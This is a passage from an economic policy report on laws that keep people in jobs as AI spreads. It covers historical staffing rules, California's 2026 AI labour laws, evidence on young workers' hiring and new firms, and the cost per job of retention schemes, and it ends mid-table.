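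The same government also wants firms to adopt AI quickly. Michigan Public reports that the country's top leaders are pushing AI, and that adoption is far more extensive than in the United States. Managers of state firms therefore answer to an owner that wants them both to automate more and to hire more graduates. Between 1998 and 2007, when state firms had cheap capital and less pressure to hire, they replaced workers with machines and became more profitable. Cheap AI gives them the same opportunity again, and how many workers they replace will depend on how much profit the state is willing to give up for each job.

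## Case histories of rules that require a person in the job

A staffing rule requires a person in a particular job, whereas China's state firms had to employ a certain number of people regardless of the work they did. American unions and legislatures have used staffing rules to keep people in particular jobs for more than a century, sometimes long after a machine had taken over the work. Three of these jobs have histories long enough to show why they lasted and why they ended.

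### Firemen on diesel locomotives

A fireman on a steam locomotive fed the fire and watched the boiler. A diesel has neither, but in 1937 American railroads agreed with the firemen's union to put a fireman on most diesels weighing more than 90,000 pounds. Railroads ran few diesels then, so the agreement cost them little. By 1960 diesels had almost entirely replaced steam locomotives, and the railroads were paying tens of thousands of firemen to ride in the cab.

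The union argued that a second person could watch for signals and help if the engineer fell ill. A presidential commission rejected this argument for freight and yard work in 1962. To prevent a strike, Congress ordered binding arbitration in August 1963, its first such order in a peacetime labour dispute. The arbitrators' award of 26 November 1963 let the railroads abolish about 90% of firemen's posts in freight and yard service. The railroads could dismiss firemen with less than two years' service if they gave them severance pay. Those with ten years or more could generally stay until they retired or left.

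The railroads eliminated roughly 18,000 posts while the award was in force. A 1972 settlement let the remaining freight posts disappear as their holders left, and kept the fireman's job mainly as training for future engineers. The rule lasted 26 years before the award and 35 before the final settlement.

Competition from trucks did much to end the rule requiring firemen on locomotives. Railroads carried about two thirds of intercity freight just after the Second World War and well under half by 1960, so they could not simply pass the firemen's wages on to customers.

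Some states also had "full-crew" laws, which set a minimum number of people on a train. Courts generally upheld them. In 1968 the Supreme Court upheld those of Arkansas, reasoning that legislators should decide whether the extra safety was worth the money. But voters repealed California's law in 1964 and Washington's in 1966.

### Train crews since the firemen

A typical freight crew in 1960 had five members: an engineer, a fireman, a conductor and two brakemen. By the 1990s most had two. Union contracts protected many of these posts, which the railroads gradually bought out by sharing some of the savings with the workers who remained and promising not to dismiss current staff.

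The dispute over train crews is now about whether to require a second person. When the Federal Railroad Administration first proposed a two-person minimum in 2016, it conceded that it had no conclusive statistics on whether one-person crews were less safe. It dropped the proposal in 2019 and tried to override state crew laws, but a federal appeals court threw out that decision in 2021. The derailment of a train carrying toxic chemicals in East Palestine, Ohio, added to the pressure for a rule, although that train had three people on board. In April 2024, the agency issued a rule that requires two people on most trains, with exceptions mainly for smaller railroads.

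Railroads challenged the 2024 federal rule in court. Because it is a regulation, not a statute, a later administration can withdraw it without Congress. In 2026 the second crew member's job therefore depends on union contracts and state laws as well as the federal rule.

Contracts can protect workers more directly than a crew rule. In September 2025, Union Pacific promised career-long jobs to members of the conductors' union SMART-TD if regulators approved its merger with Norfolk Southern. The promise covers current conductors but does not oblige the railroad to hire new ones.

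### New York's newspaper printers

New York's printers had made a similar bargain half a century earlier. Their union controlled the composing rooms, where they set newspapers in metal type. Union rules required them to set some advertisements that had already arrived ready to print, and then throw the type away. The Supreme Court allowed this practice in 1953 because the printers did perform the work, even though it was useless.

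A strike partly over automation shut down New York City's major newspapers for 114 days in 1962 and 1963. The city had seven major dailies before the strike and three by the end of 1967. Evidently, a union could block new machines and still see its members' employers close.

In 1974 the printers' union let the *New York Times* and the *Daily News* automate as they liked in exchange for lifetime jobs for about 1,800 printers. The *Times* set its last edition in metal type in July 1978 and moved printers to other production work. The guarantee did not cover anyone hired later.

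Closing the guarantee to newcomers limited its cost. Suppose the machines could save 30% of each printer's wage at first and 90% after 20 years, and 6% of the remaining printers left each year. The guarantee would initially cost the papers 540 printers' wages a year (30% of 1,800). After 20 years, it would cover only 522 printers and cost about 470 wages a year. If the papers had to keep all 1,800 posts filled, the annual cost would triple to 1,620 wages.

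The guarantee still depended on the employer staying solvent. The *Daily News* went bankrupt in 1991, and its prospective buyer did not want to take on the printers' lifetime jobs. A federal appeals court allowed the paper to reject the printers' contract in 1992. The guarantee had lasted 18 years there, so a printer who was 40 in 1974 lost it at 58, before reaching retirement age.

### Pump attendants in New Jersey and Oregon

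New Jersey banned self-service gasoline in 1949, after a station owner named Irving Reingold had used self-service pumps to undercut his rivals. The official reason was fire safety, although the rivals clearly stood to gain from the ban. New Jersey's Supreme Court upheld the law in 1951, the same year Oregon passed its own ban.

Self-service later became normal almost everywhere else without a surge in fires, but the bans survived. They cost each driver very little. An attendant who costs $15 an hour and serves 30 cars in that time, each buying 12 gallons, adds about four cents to the price of a gallon, or roughly $26 a year for somebody who fills up once a week. The economists Johnson and Romeo estimated in 2000 that the bans raised prices by three to five cents a gallon. Low fuel taxes hid this cost in New Jersey for decades, because gasoline was often cheaper there than in neighbouring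 states.

Oregon weakened its ban on self-service gas by adding exceptions. A 2015 law allowed self-service at night in thinly populated counties, where stations struggled to find staff. The state later allowed it there during the day too, and suspended the ban during emergencies, including the pandemic, so many people in Oregon had pumped their own gas before the repeal in August 2023. The repeal law still requires stations in the more populous counties to staff at least half of their pumps and charge the same price for both kinds of service.

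Oregon's repeal left New Jersey as the only state with a full ban on self-service gasoline. New Jersey's law doesn't cover electric charging, so drivers who switch to electric cars stop paying for attendants even while the law remains in force.

### Why some posts lasted longer

| Post | Safety reason | Competitors without the rule | Cost to customers | Open to newcomers | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
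| Firemen on diesels | Yes, disputed | Trucks | Large enough to matter to shippers | Yes, until the award | 1937 to 1963, with the last freight posts phased out after 1972 |
| New York printers | No | Other papers, television | Hard to pass on | No | From 1974, but only to 1992 at the *Daily News* |
| Oregon attendants | Yes, disputed | None nearby for most drivers | A few cents a gallon | Yes | 1951 to 2023 |
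| New Jersey attendants | Yes, disputed | None nearby for most drivers | A few cents a gallon | Yes | Since 1949 |

These are famous cases rather than a random sample, and people tend to remember the posts that lasted unreasonably long. Still, a safety reason seems to help a rule more in court than in politics. The rules requiring firemen, attendants and full crews all had a safety reason. Judges deferred to it, but Congress or voters still ended the rules once the cost became an issue.

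Protection from competition did more to preserve the attendants' jobs. Every station in New Jersey had to employ attendants, so no local rival could undercut the others by operating without them. Oregon's stations had the same protection, but a shortage of workers gave their owners a reason to oppose the ban on self-service. Widespread automation would probably ease such shortages, removing one reason to oppose staffing rules.

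A required attendant adds little more than 1% to the price of gasoline at $3.20 a gallon, but many of the jobs AI threatens account for most of the price of a service. Suppose a counselling session costs $150, of which $105 pays for the therapist, and AI could do the therapist's work for a tenth as much. The session would cost $55.50 with AI, so a rule requiring a human would make it 2.7 times as expensive.

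### California's laws of 2026

Legislators have recently written several rules for jobs that AI has barely begun to take over, with the largest group in California. Unions sought nine AI bills there in 2026 and got seven (Johnson, 2026, *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*). The unions had told Governor Gavin Newsom that his decisions would affect their support for a presidential run. Merchant calls the new laws some of the strongest AI protections for workers in the United States, but notes that there are few others and that compromises narrowed several of them.

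Starting in July 2027, SB 947, the best-known of these bills, bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss somebody, according to the bill text in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026). If an employer relies primarily on such a system, a person must corroborate the decision. The employee must also receive written notice and can ask for a description of their own data that the system used.

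Newsom had vetoed an earlier version, SB 7, in October 2025. Bloomberg Law's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025) reported that he found its rules overly broad. The 2026 bill lost an appeals process, workers' right to sue and its coverage of contractors on its way through the legislature, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *On AI, Newsom Gives Labor Only Some of What It Demanded* (2026). An earlier draft also required the human reviewer to conduct an independent investigation. Under the version that passed, the reviewer may use the same data as the software, as the employers' law firm CDF Labor Law explains in *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026). A reviewer who does so may repeat the software's mistakes.

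SB 947 allows a company to dismiss people whose work AI has taken over, even a whole department, as long as a manager makes the decision. Chinese courts, by contrast, have ruled against employers in similar cases. The law also creates little work for reviewers. A large employer that dismissed 1,000 people a year on a system's recommendation and spent half an hour reviewing each case would need 500 hours of human work, about a quarter of one full-time job. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, although the Labor Commissioner can also seek remedies such as reinstatement.

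The law on clinical decisions, AB 1979, protects more work. The April version prohibited clinical decisions based solely on the output of a decision-support system, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026). A later analysis by the board shows that by July, a provider only had to take "reasonable steps" to let licensed staff use their own judgment. Hospitals were neutral on the amended bill, according to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*.

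But AB 1979 also forbids providers to let AI independently perform any clinical function that the law reserves for a licensed professional, according to CalMatters' *AB 1979*. This is a staffing rule, but how much work it protects depends on which functions other laws reserve, and legislators could shorten that list without amending AB 1979. It also does not limit how many patients one nurse or doctor can oversee with the help of AI.

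A similar new rule in California bars lawyers from fully handing over core legal work, such as drafting briefs or giving legal judgment, to AI, according to the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026). Because the rule bars only full delegation, a lawyer who reviews and edits 20 AI-drafted briefs a week may well comply, and could replace several colleagues who used to write them.

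Two other laws, AB 2148 and SB 928, reserve jobs in education for humans. An early draft of AB 2148, the law for schools, would also have protected staff who refused to use educational technology (CalMatters, *AB 2148*, 2026). The final text only requires staff to be human, so it does not seem to stop a school from leaving a counsellor's post vacant and buying software that does part of the job.

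The other education law, SB 928, covers librarians, counsellors and coaches at California State University as well as teachers. Local News Matters' *Cal State faculty push to prevent AI tools from replacing them* (2026) found few examples of the university trying to replace faculty with AI. But the university uses AI heavily. In May it extended its ChatGPT contract by three years at $13 million a year, according to the California Assembly Committee on Higher Education.

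Newsom vetoed two bills from the unions' list, both on health care. According to the Lost Coast Outpost article, they were still undecided on the day of the announcement. One would have prohibited replacing mental health workers with AI, and the other would have protected health workers who refused to follow an AI recommendation. The governor rejected the bill that most plainly reserved jobs for people but signed weaker rules on human judgment.

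### Counselling, checkouts, trucks and ports

Illinois reserves psychotherapy for licensed therapists and bars community colleges from replacing faculty with AI. Nevada has banned AI in school counselling, according to PYMNTS's *States Move to Regulate Workplace Tech as Automation, Monitoring Spread Across Sectors* (2025). Rhode Island passed a law in 2026 that lets AI support mental health care but not replace therapeutic functions, according to Khan's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* (2026).

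Most people accept the reason for these rules, which is that bad therapy can do serious harm. But therapists are much more exposed to competition than New Jersey's attendants. Someone in Illinois who cannot afford a therapist can describe the same problems to a general-purpose chatbot. The state can stop a company from selling this as therapy, but it will be harder to stop people from having the conversation. A therapist's job could remain legally protected while fewer and fewer clients pay for it. School counsellors covered by Nevada's rule are less exposed to this loss of clients because a public budget pays them.

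Some laws protect jobs less than they seem to. Bloomberg Government described an Oregon rule as restricting the replacement of nurses with AI, but PYMNTS describes it, and a similar rule in California, as a ban on advertising a chatbot as a licensed nurse. A hospital could comply with such a ban by calling the software something else.

A rule in Long Beach, California, comes closer to setting the amount of work. Since 2025, it has required larger grocery and drug stores to have one employee for every three self-checkout machines. Some stores closed their self-checkouts in response, which pushed customers back to staffed lanes or to stores elsewhere. A ratio like this discourages stores from using the machines much as a tax would, because it raises the cost of each additional one. But the Long Beach rule doesn't apply to a shop in the next city or to an online grocer.

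Governors have been less willing to reserve jobs in transport. In 2025, they vetoed bills on delivery drivers in California and Colorado. Bloomberg Government also reported the veto of a California bill that would have discouraged automation of longshore jobs. In 2023 and 2024, Governor Newsom had vetoed bills that would have required a person in heavy self-driving trucks.

These bills had a safety argument at least as strong as the one for pump attendants. But they were opposed by powerful companies that had already invested in testing or running driverless vehicles, and they would have added to the cost of almost everything that moves by truck. Ports have an additional problem, because shippers can send containers to another coast. Dockworkers on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts instead won limits on automation in a six-year contract in early 2025, after a three-day strike. They succeeded partly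 because one union covered the competing ports on both coasts.

### Keeping a job, or signing for it

Khan sorts American "human-in-the-loop" laws by how much they ask of the person. Some only require human involvement or review. Others let workers override the software, give their own evaluation more weight, or reserve particular tasks for them. Khan warns that even a cursory review can serve as an escape clause. The difference matters for employment because the amount of work that each kind of rule protects varies enormously:

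| Rule | What the employer must do | Human work it secures |
|---|---|---|
| Long Beach self-checkouts | Staff the machines at a fixed ratio | Grows with the number of machines |
| Illinois psychotherapy | Use a licensed therapist | The therapy itself |
| California AB 1979 | Keep AI from independently doing licensed clinical work | Some involvement in each reserved function |
| California SB 928 | Name a qualified person as instructor of each course | At least one responsible person per course |
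| California SB 947 | Have a person corroborate certain dismissals | Minutes or hours per case |
| California SB 951 | Disclose when AI causes a mass layoff | None |

A requirement that a person review AI output is especially vulnerable to improvements in the AI. Suppose an insurer's claims handler takes an hour to assess a claim alone and 15 minutes to check the software's assessment. The requirement then preserves a quarter of the work. If the software becomes so reliable that the handler approves each claim in one minute, the requirement preserves less than 2%, even though the insurer still complies with it.

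Notice laws leave layoff decisions to the employer. SB 951, which takes effect in July 2027, adds AI to the reasons employers must disclose under California's law on mass layoffs. The existing law covers layoffs of 50 or more people within 30 days at employers with at least 75 staff, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 951*. A firm that replaces 49 people in a month, or stops hiring, stays below the threshold.

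The California Chamber of Commerce and many other business groups opposed SB 951, which only requires disclosures from employers. It met more resistance than SB 928, which reserves jobs for people, probably because SB 951 applies to large private employers that are laying people off now, while SB 928 does not yet cost anyone much.

Disclosure rules may not produce good information. New York has asked employers since 2025 whether AI caused a mass layoff, but Giella reports that no notice cited AI in the year after the change. Meanwhile, employers nationwide publicly attributed tens of thousands of job cuts to AI. Connecticut began requiring similar disclosures in October 2026, and a bill in Congress would create a national reporting requirement.

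A stronger bill proposed in Minnesota would require employers to give 90 days' notice before deploying technology that could displace workers, and to provide a transition period with a chance to retrain, according to HR Dive. If AI could do a $60,000 employee's work for 30% of the wage, a three-month delay would cost the employer $10,500 in lost savings. The maximum fine is $10,000 per employee, so paying it would be slightly cheaper than waiting, but the firm would also lose access to state contracts.

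### What the public supports

Surveys show broad support for limiting automation, but the answers depend heavily on the question. When the Pew Research Center asked Americans to choose between two statements in 2017, 58% said there should be limits on how many jobs businesses can replace with machines, even if the machines are better and cheaper, while 41% said businesses are justified in replacing people if machines can do better work at lower cost. A majority of both parties' supporters chose limits. When Pew asked about restricting machines mainly to dangerous or unhealthy jobs, 85% were in favour.

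Neither question mentioned higher prices or named an occupation. Friis and Riley (2025), in *Performance or Principle*, asked about 940 occupations separately. Their respondents supported automating 30% of them with AI as it was then, and 58% if AI could outperform people at lower cost. They considered only about 12% morally off limits however good the AI became. These included caregiving, therapy and religious leadership, which are similar to the "nostalgic" jobs that some economists expect people to keep doing. Support for most staffing rules may therefore shrink as AI improves, though probably not for rules covering therapy.

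People also value services they already know. In a 2022 Rutgers-Eagleton poll, 73% of New Jersey residents preferred to have an attendant pump their gas, and 22% preferred to do it themselves. The poll measured preference, not willingness to pay, but most residents evidently did not feel burdened by the state's ban on self-service gas.

Voters can reject a staffing rule once opponents campaign on cost, even when the rule covers one of the most trusted professions. In 2018, about 70% of Massachusetts voters rejected limits on how many patients a hospital could assign to each nurse, after hospitals warned of closures and higher spending.

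AI itself was still a low priority for voters in the spring of 2026. In an open-ended Fox News poll cited in Free Systems' *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, at most 1% of respondents named it as the most important issue. Free Systems predicts that a real backlash will begin if unemployment rises by at least two percentage points and people blame AI, though it admits that the two-point threshold is a guess. It expects demands for sector-wide moratoria and mandatory worker consent to automation, which would be far stronger than California's laws.

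### Federal pre-emption

Congress could also override state rules. PYMNTS reported that technology companies have pushed for this. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and called for a national standard to replace many of them.

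An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, and California passed its package despite the order. The order called for federal legislation but exempted some subjects from it, including states' own use of AI. Rules for public schools and state universities might therefore survive a federal law that removed similar rules for private employers. Licensing rules for therapists and doctors also have some protection from federal override, because states have traditionally regulated those professions. Rules for trucks and trains are more vulnerable, since they directly affect interstate commerce and federal agencies already regulate both industries.

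## Data on hiring, new firms and relocation

Employment can shrink even if a mandate protects every current employee. Firms can leave vacated posts empty, new firms can start with fewer people, and work can move to places where the mandate does not apply.

### Halving a workforce without a dismissal

Suppose a firm with 1,000 employees may not dismiss anybody. Each year 5% of the remaining staff retire or resign, and the firm replaces none of them. After *t* years it employs

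*1,000 × 0.95^t*

people, which is 599 after ten years and 488 after 14. The workforce halves in about 13.5 years. If the firm used to recruit people at 22, its youngest employee is by then about 36.

How fast a workforce shrinks depends mostly on turnover. If 10% of workers leave each year and none are replaced, the workforce halves in under seven years. If 5% leave and the firm fills half of the vacancies, halving takes 27 years. A firm with many fixed-term contracts can shrink faster by letting them expire.

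### Job cuts that employers attribute to AI

Counts of layoffs do not capture this kind of decline. The best-known count is by Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs. It recorded 142,393 American job cuts that employers blamed on AI in the first eleven months of 2026. Giella reports 54,694 for the same months of 2025. Announced cuts of all kinds came to 1,170,821 in the 2025 period, according to IndustryWeek's *November Challenger Report* (2025), so AI's share was less than 5%, compared with 21% in 2026. The share rose so sharply partly because other cuts fell. Had the total stayed at its 2025 level, AI would have accounted for 12%.

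The monthly figures are erratic. In May 2026 employers blamed AI for 38,579 of 97,006 job cuts, more than a quarter of all the cuts they attributed to AI over the eleven months. After three months with few such cuts, the number rose in November, when insurers and makers of consumer products cited AI, as did technology companies.

These figures are weak evidence of what AI has done, because employers choose the reason and nobody checks it. A company with falling sales may prefer to tell investors that it is modernising, while one that fears bad publicity or a lawsuit may call AI-related cuts a reorganisation. New York employers, who have to state the reason in an official notice, did not cite AI in the first year. Many layoffs also have several causes, and a company may cut staff to pay for AI long before the AI can do their work. The count covers announced cuts, and CME Group (2026) warns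 that it does not separate those planned for the near future from later ones.

### Robots in German factories

Better evidence comes from records that follow individual workers. Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021), in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, used social security data on private-sector employees in 402 German districts from 1994 to 2014. They had no robot counts for each district, so they estimated them from the district's mix of industries and how many robots each industry installed nationally. Because something else might have caused German industries both to buy robots and to change their hiring, they relied on the part of robot adoption that they could predict from adoption in the same industries in seven other European countries.

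Each additional robot cost about 1.7 manufacturing jobs. Other industries gained about two, mostly in firms that sell services to other businesses, so total employment hardly changed. The lost manufacturing jobs break down as follows for each additional robot per 1,000 workers:

| Group | Change, as % of manufacturing employment in 1994 |
|---|---|
| Manufacturing workers of 1994 still at the same plant | +0.17 |
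| Manufacturing workers of 1994 now at another manufacturing plant | −0.25 |
| People who entered the labour market after 1994 | −0.25 |
| People who came from other industries, other regions or unemployment | −0.14 |
| All manufacturing workers | −0.47 |

Robots made workers more likely to stay at their plant, and three quarters of this effect came from people who changed occupation within it. Those who left had more trouble finding another factory job. On balance, people already in manufacturing account for only about a sixth of the lost jobs, while young people who never entered it account for more than half. More young people started in services instead, and more went to university.

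Dismissal law may explain part of this. Slides by Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2018) on an earlier version of the research, *Adjusting to Robots*, listed legal firing costs and retraining as reasons why firms moved people between occupations. The 2021 paper found that robots increased retention twice as much in regions with high union membership as in those with low membership. Dauth and colleagues treat membership as a rough measure of worker protection and caution that the regions may differ in other ways.

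The estimates suggest that stronger protection for existing staff did not come at the expense of newcomers, since young people lost fewer factory jobs in the highly unionised regions. But neither regional estimate for young people is precise enough to rule out no effect. Even the total loss of manufacturing jobs becomes statistically uncertain once the calculation allows for districts with similar industries having similar outcomes, though the retention effect is more robust.

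German firms also had a long time to adjust. The average district gained a predicted 4.6 robots per 1,000 workers over twenty years, which implies a loss of about 2% of manufacturing jobs. Many plants lose more people than that in a single year through retirement and resignation. If 5% of staff leave each year, a firm can shed 23% of its workforce in five years without dismissing anyone. Dismissal law would begin to constrain the firm only if it wanted to cut more than that, as it would if it could automate a third of its work in those five years.

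The business services where so many young Germans found jobs included information technology. AI can do much of that work, so the next group of young people may not find service jobs as easily.

### Young workers in American payroll data

The most detailed evidence on AI itself covers the United States. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) update their 2025 study. They use records from the payroll company ADP on a fixed set of firms that together had 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month from January 2021 to June 2026. They rank occupations by exposure to AI, based on the share of tasks that a language model could greatly speed up.

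OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Between then and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Young people's employment in exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace:

*1 − 0.89/1.10 = 0.19*

By the same measure, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations still grew by about 4%.

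The gap came from reduced hiring. Young people left or lost their jobs less often than before, and the rate fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in barely exposed ones. American employers can generally dismiss people without giving a reason, so strict dismissal laws do not explain why they cut hiring instead of laying people off. A ban on dismissals would have saved few of these jobs, much as a ban in Fofanah's simulation could not stop AI from filling vacancies. Graduates in exposed jobs may be an exception, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study of unemployment claims in California that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among them.

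How people use AI also seems to matter. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where users of Anthropic's Claude mostly delegated whole tasks to it. It did not show the same decline in occupations where users mostly had Claude help with their own work. This pattern is harder to explain by a general slump in office work.

### What else could explain the gap

Critics have proposed several other causes. Occupations exposed to AI boomed during the pandemic and had begun to decline relative to others before ChatGPT appeared. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that by November 2022 these occupations had returned to their relative position of 2018 and 2019, and then fell about 17 percentage points below it.

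Interest rates also rose sharply in 2022. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), a reply to critics, the same three economists argued that this does not explain why entry-level hiring fell so disproportionately. The August revision tests several of the rival explanations by comparing the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed:

| Adjustment | Estimated relative change in employment at ages 22 to 25 |
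|---|---|
| None | −17.9% |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8% |
| Remote work | −15.2% |
| Share of graduates in the occupation | −9.1% |
| All three | −8.0% |

The last estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Education is the most serious difficulty because most exposed occupations employ many graduates. If something else has hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the unadjusted figure includes that harm in AI's apparent effect. But if AI replaces the kind of knowledge people learn at college, adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. Lambert and Schindler also found a much larger role for remote work in data from online profiles and job advertisements. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have measured a causal effect.

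ADP's clients also tend to be larger than the average firm. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the occupations most and least exposed to AI was 13% in the ADP data but 2% in a national Census Bureau survey, too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources match closely for professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20%. Entry-level hiring in American offices has therefore probably weakened about as much as the payroll data suggest. But the 19% figure should not be applied to all young workers, and how much of it is due to AI remains uncertain.

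*AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) reports that newer data from Revelio Labs, which tracks online profiles, show a similar gap of 20% for the youngest workers and 7% for workers of all ages by August 2026. The paper also cites Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), who found no effect on earnings or hours in Danish administrative records and could rule out effects larger than 2% two years after people adopted AI. This does not necessarily contradict the American finding, because averages across all ages barely moved in the ADP data either, and the Danish study covers the tools of 2023 and 2024, which could do far less than those of 2026.

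### Firms that never had the staff

A rule that binds only existing employers covers less of the economy each year, even if all of them obey it. Esposito and Zhang used Census Bureau data to separate jobs at existing American firms from jobs at new ones while computers spread. Their totals show how the reach of such a rule would have changed if Congress had applied it in 1978 to every firm founded earlier:

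| Year | Jobs at firms founded before 1978 (millions) | Jobs at later firms (millions) | Share of jobs under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 67.7 | 2.6 | 96% |
| 1983 | 62.1 | 11.9 | 84% |
| 1988 | 63.5 | 24.9 | 72% |
| 1993 | 60.1 | 33.0 | 65% |
| 1998 | 62.0 | 45.7 | 58% |

The older firms lost 5.7 million jobs on balance, while firms founded later added 43 million. Each year's new firms together still had about 80% of their original number of jobs five years later.

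Most of this was ordinary business turnover that would have happened without computers. Esposito and Zhang looked for the effect of automation by comparing 84 industries according to how closely new automation patents matched the work people did there. By 1982, employment at existing firms had clearly fallen further behind in the more exposed industries. For a typical difference in exposure, the gap was about 5% of the industry's 1978 employment. New firms had made up less than a fifth of that gap. By 1998 they seem to have made up more than half, but the margins of error are larger than the estimates. The 1998 result for existing firms also changes sign if industries are weighted equally instead of by size. The data support early losses at existing firms much better than a later recovery through new ones.

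The same comparison shows no measurable effect from language models so far. Across 72 American industries, workplaces that were already open in late 2022 had lost jobs equal to 13.6% of 2019 employment by early 2026, while newly opened ones had added 16.2%. Neither figure differed measurably between industries with high and low exposure to AI. Esposito and Zhang acknowledge that this result is consistent both with AI spreading gradually and with AI having no effect.

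AI seems to be encouraging people to start businesses. Two studies that Esposito and Zhang cite found 10% to 20% more new firms in industries where AI can help most with starting a firm, and one of the studies found that the new firms were smaller. The number of American businesses without employees grew by 1.56 million in 2024, while private payrolls grew by 0.89 million jobs. Most of these businesses are part-time, and the count does not show how many exist because of AI, but an employment mandate would not apply to any of them.

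Small entrants can also undermine the jobs that a mandate protects. Suppose wages are 60% of an insurance broker's revenue. New competitors that rely on AI win half its customers, but the law forbids it to cut staff. Wages now equal 120% of revenue, and the broker will fail unless somebody covers the difference. If the competitors need a fifth as many people for the same business, they will add only a tenth as many jobs as the broker has.

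A government could extend the rule to new firms, as New Jersey did by requiring attendants at every gas station. But this might discourage people from starting firms, and new firms supplied all of the net job growth between 1982 and 1998. Esposito and Zhang's own model suggests that new activity could supply jobs again. In the model, AI becomes 50% more efficient over about seven years, and paid hours fall by at most 0.23% before they recover. However, the model assumes that checking a task done by AI always takes a person a fifth of the time the task originally took. It therefore leaves out AI that needs almost no checking, the case where a mandate would matter most.

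### Moving the work abroad

In *Should I stay or should I go?*, Dewit, Görg and Montagna (2003) compared investment flows between OECD countries with measures of how strict each country's dismissal laws were. Companies invested less in a foreign country if its rules were less favourable to them than those at home. But strict rules at home discouraged companies from investing abroad, an effect Dewit and colleagues call "domestic anchorage".

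Olney (2013), in *A race to the bottom?*, found that countries attracted more foreign investment, especially of the more mobile kinds, when they relaxed employment protection. Olney also found that governments undercut each other's standards to attract investment. A country with a strict mandate would therefore face pressure from its neighbours as well as from its own employers.

Dismissal costs probably do less to keep jobs in a country as staff leave. Once an employee retires, the company can fill the post abroad without paying any dismissal cost. At 5% annual turnover, half of the jobs could move within 14 years. Strict rules may therefore keep an existing office open for a long time but still lead the company to open its next one in another country.

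AI services make some of this investment unnecessary. To move back-office work in 2003, a company usually had to open an office abroad or hire a contractor with staff there. It can now rent a model over the internet. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) describes how a few large technology companies control the computing, models and software that European users depend on. Payments to these companies are purchases of services, so a study of foreign investment would not count them.

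A company can avoid a duty to employ people by buying finished work from abroad, but not by renting a foreign model, because the duty applies to the employer wherever the software runs. Suppose a German publisher may not dismiss its ten translators. It can leave their posts empty as they retire and order translations from a foreign agency that has two employees and a language model. The publisher has dismissed nobody, and German dismissal law does not cover the agency.

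The work may not come back easily if the government later tightens the rule. Marciniak points out that companies find it expensive to switch providers once they have adapted their data and staff skills to one. The publisher would also have no translators left by the time the rule changed. A government could instead require that a person translate every book sold in the country, including imports. Officials would then have to establish whether a person had translated each book, which they could rarely tell from the text.

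## Estimates of what keeping workers costs as AI improves

If firms cannot escape a mandate to employ people, somebody has to pay for it. No government has yet kept large numbers of people in jobs that AI could do, so the cost can only be projected. But governments have paid firms to keep workers through recessions, and economists have estimated what each job cost the public.

### What past schemes cost per job

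In 2020 and 2021, the US government lent small firms about $800 billion through the Paycheck Protection Program. A firm did not have to repay its loan if it spent at least 60% of the money on payroll and roughly maintained employment and wages for eight to 24 weeks. These conditions had generous exceptions, and the government forgave nearly all the loans.

*The $800 Billion Paycheck Protection Program* (Autor, Cho and colleagues, 2022) uses payroll records to compare firms just below the programme's usual limit of 500 employees with firms just above it. A month after the programme began, employment had fallen by about 4% less in the smaller firms. The gap closed by September 2020. The effect was larger in firms with fewer than 50 employees. The 2020 loans preserved between 1.98 and 3 million job-years (one person employed for a year), at a cost of $169,000 to $258,000 each. The average worker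 in these jobs cost $58,200 a year in pay and benefits.

Between 23% and 34% of the money therefore paid for jobs that would otherwise have disappeared. The rest went to the firms' owners, creditors and suppliers, largely because 94% of eligible firms took a loan, whether or not they were in trouble. Congress aimed most of the 2021 loans at firms that had lost revenue, but Autor and colleagues found no sign that these loans raised employment, perhaps because the recovery was already under way.

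Australia's JobKeeper scheme paid employers A$1,500 a fortnight for each eligible worker. *How Many Jobs Did JobKeeper Keep?* (2020), a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, estimates that the payment made a worker about 20 percentage points more likely to stay employed. With 3.5 million recipients, that comes to 700,000 jobs kept, at a cost of A$100,000 each over six months. Borland and Hunt (2023), in *JobKeeper*, also concluded that each job was expensive because the scheme was not narrowly targeted. They put the cost at A$113,000 or more per job, according to The Standard's *Hefty price tag for JobKeeper program*.

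Short-time work has been cheaper, at least in firms that were hit hard. In *The heterogeneous impact of short-time work* (2021), a summary of their French research, Cahuc, Kramarz and Nevoux estimate that each job saved in the hardest-hit fifth of firms cost €2,700 in 2009, or 7% of a year's labour cost. The cost per job saved rises to 45% of a year's labour cost when it includes the money that went to all other firms, where the scheme saved no jobs.

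Germany spent €22.1 billion on short-time work in 2020, compared with €4.6 billion in 2009, according to the Bundesagentur für Arbeit's *Finanzentwicklung in der Arbeitslosenversicherung* (2021). It spent another €20.2 billion in 2021. More than 40% of the spending over the two years went to refunding social contributions that employers would otherwise have owed, based on figures in the agency's *Haushaltsplan 2022*. Kagerl's *The Employment and Windfall Effects of Short-Time Work* (2024) estimates that the scheme saved up to half a million jobs in 2020, which implies a cost of at least €44,000 per job.

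| Scheme | Cost per job kept | Period |
|---|---|---|
| US Paycheck Protection Program, 2020 loans | $169,000 to $258,000 | One year of employment |
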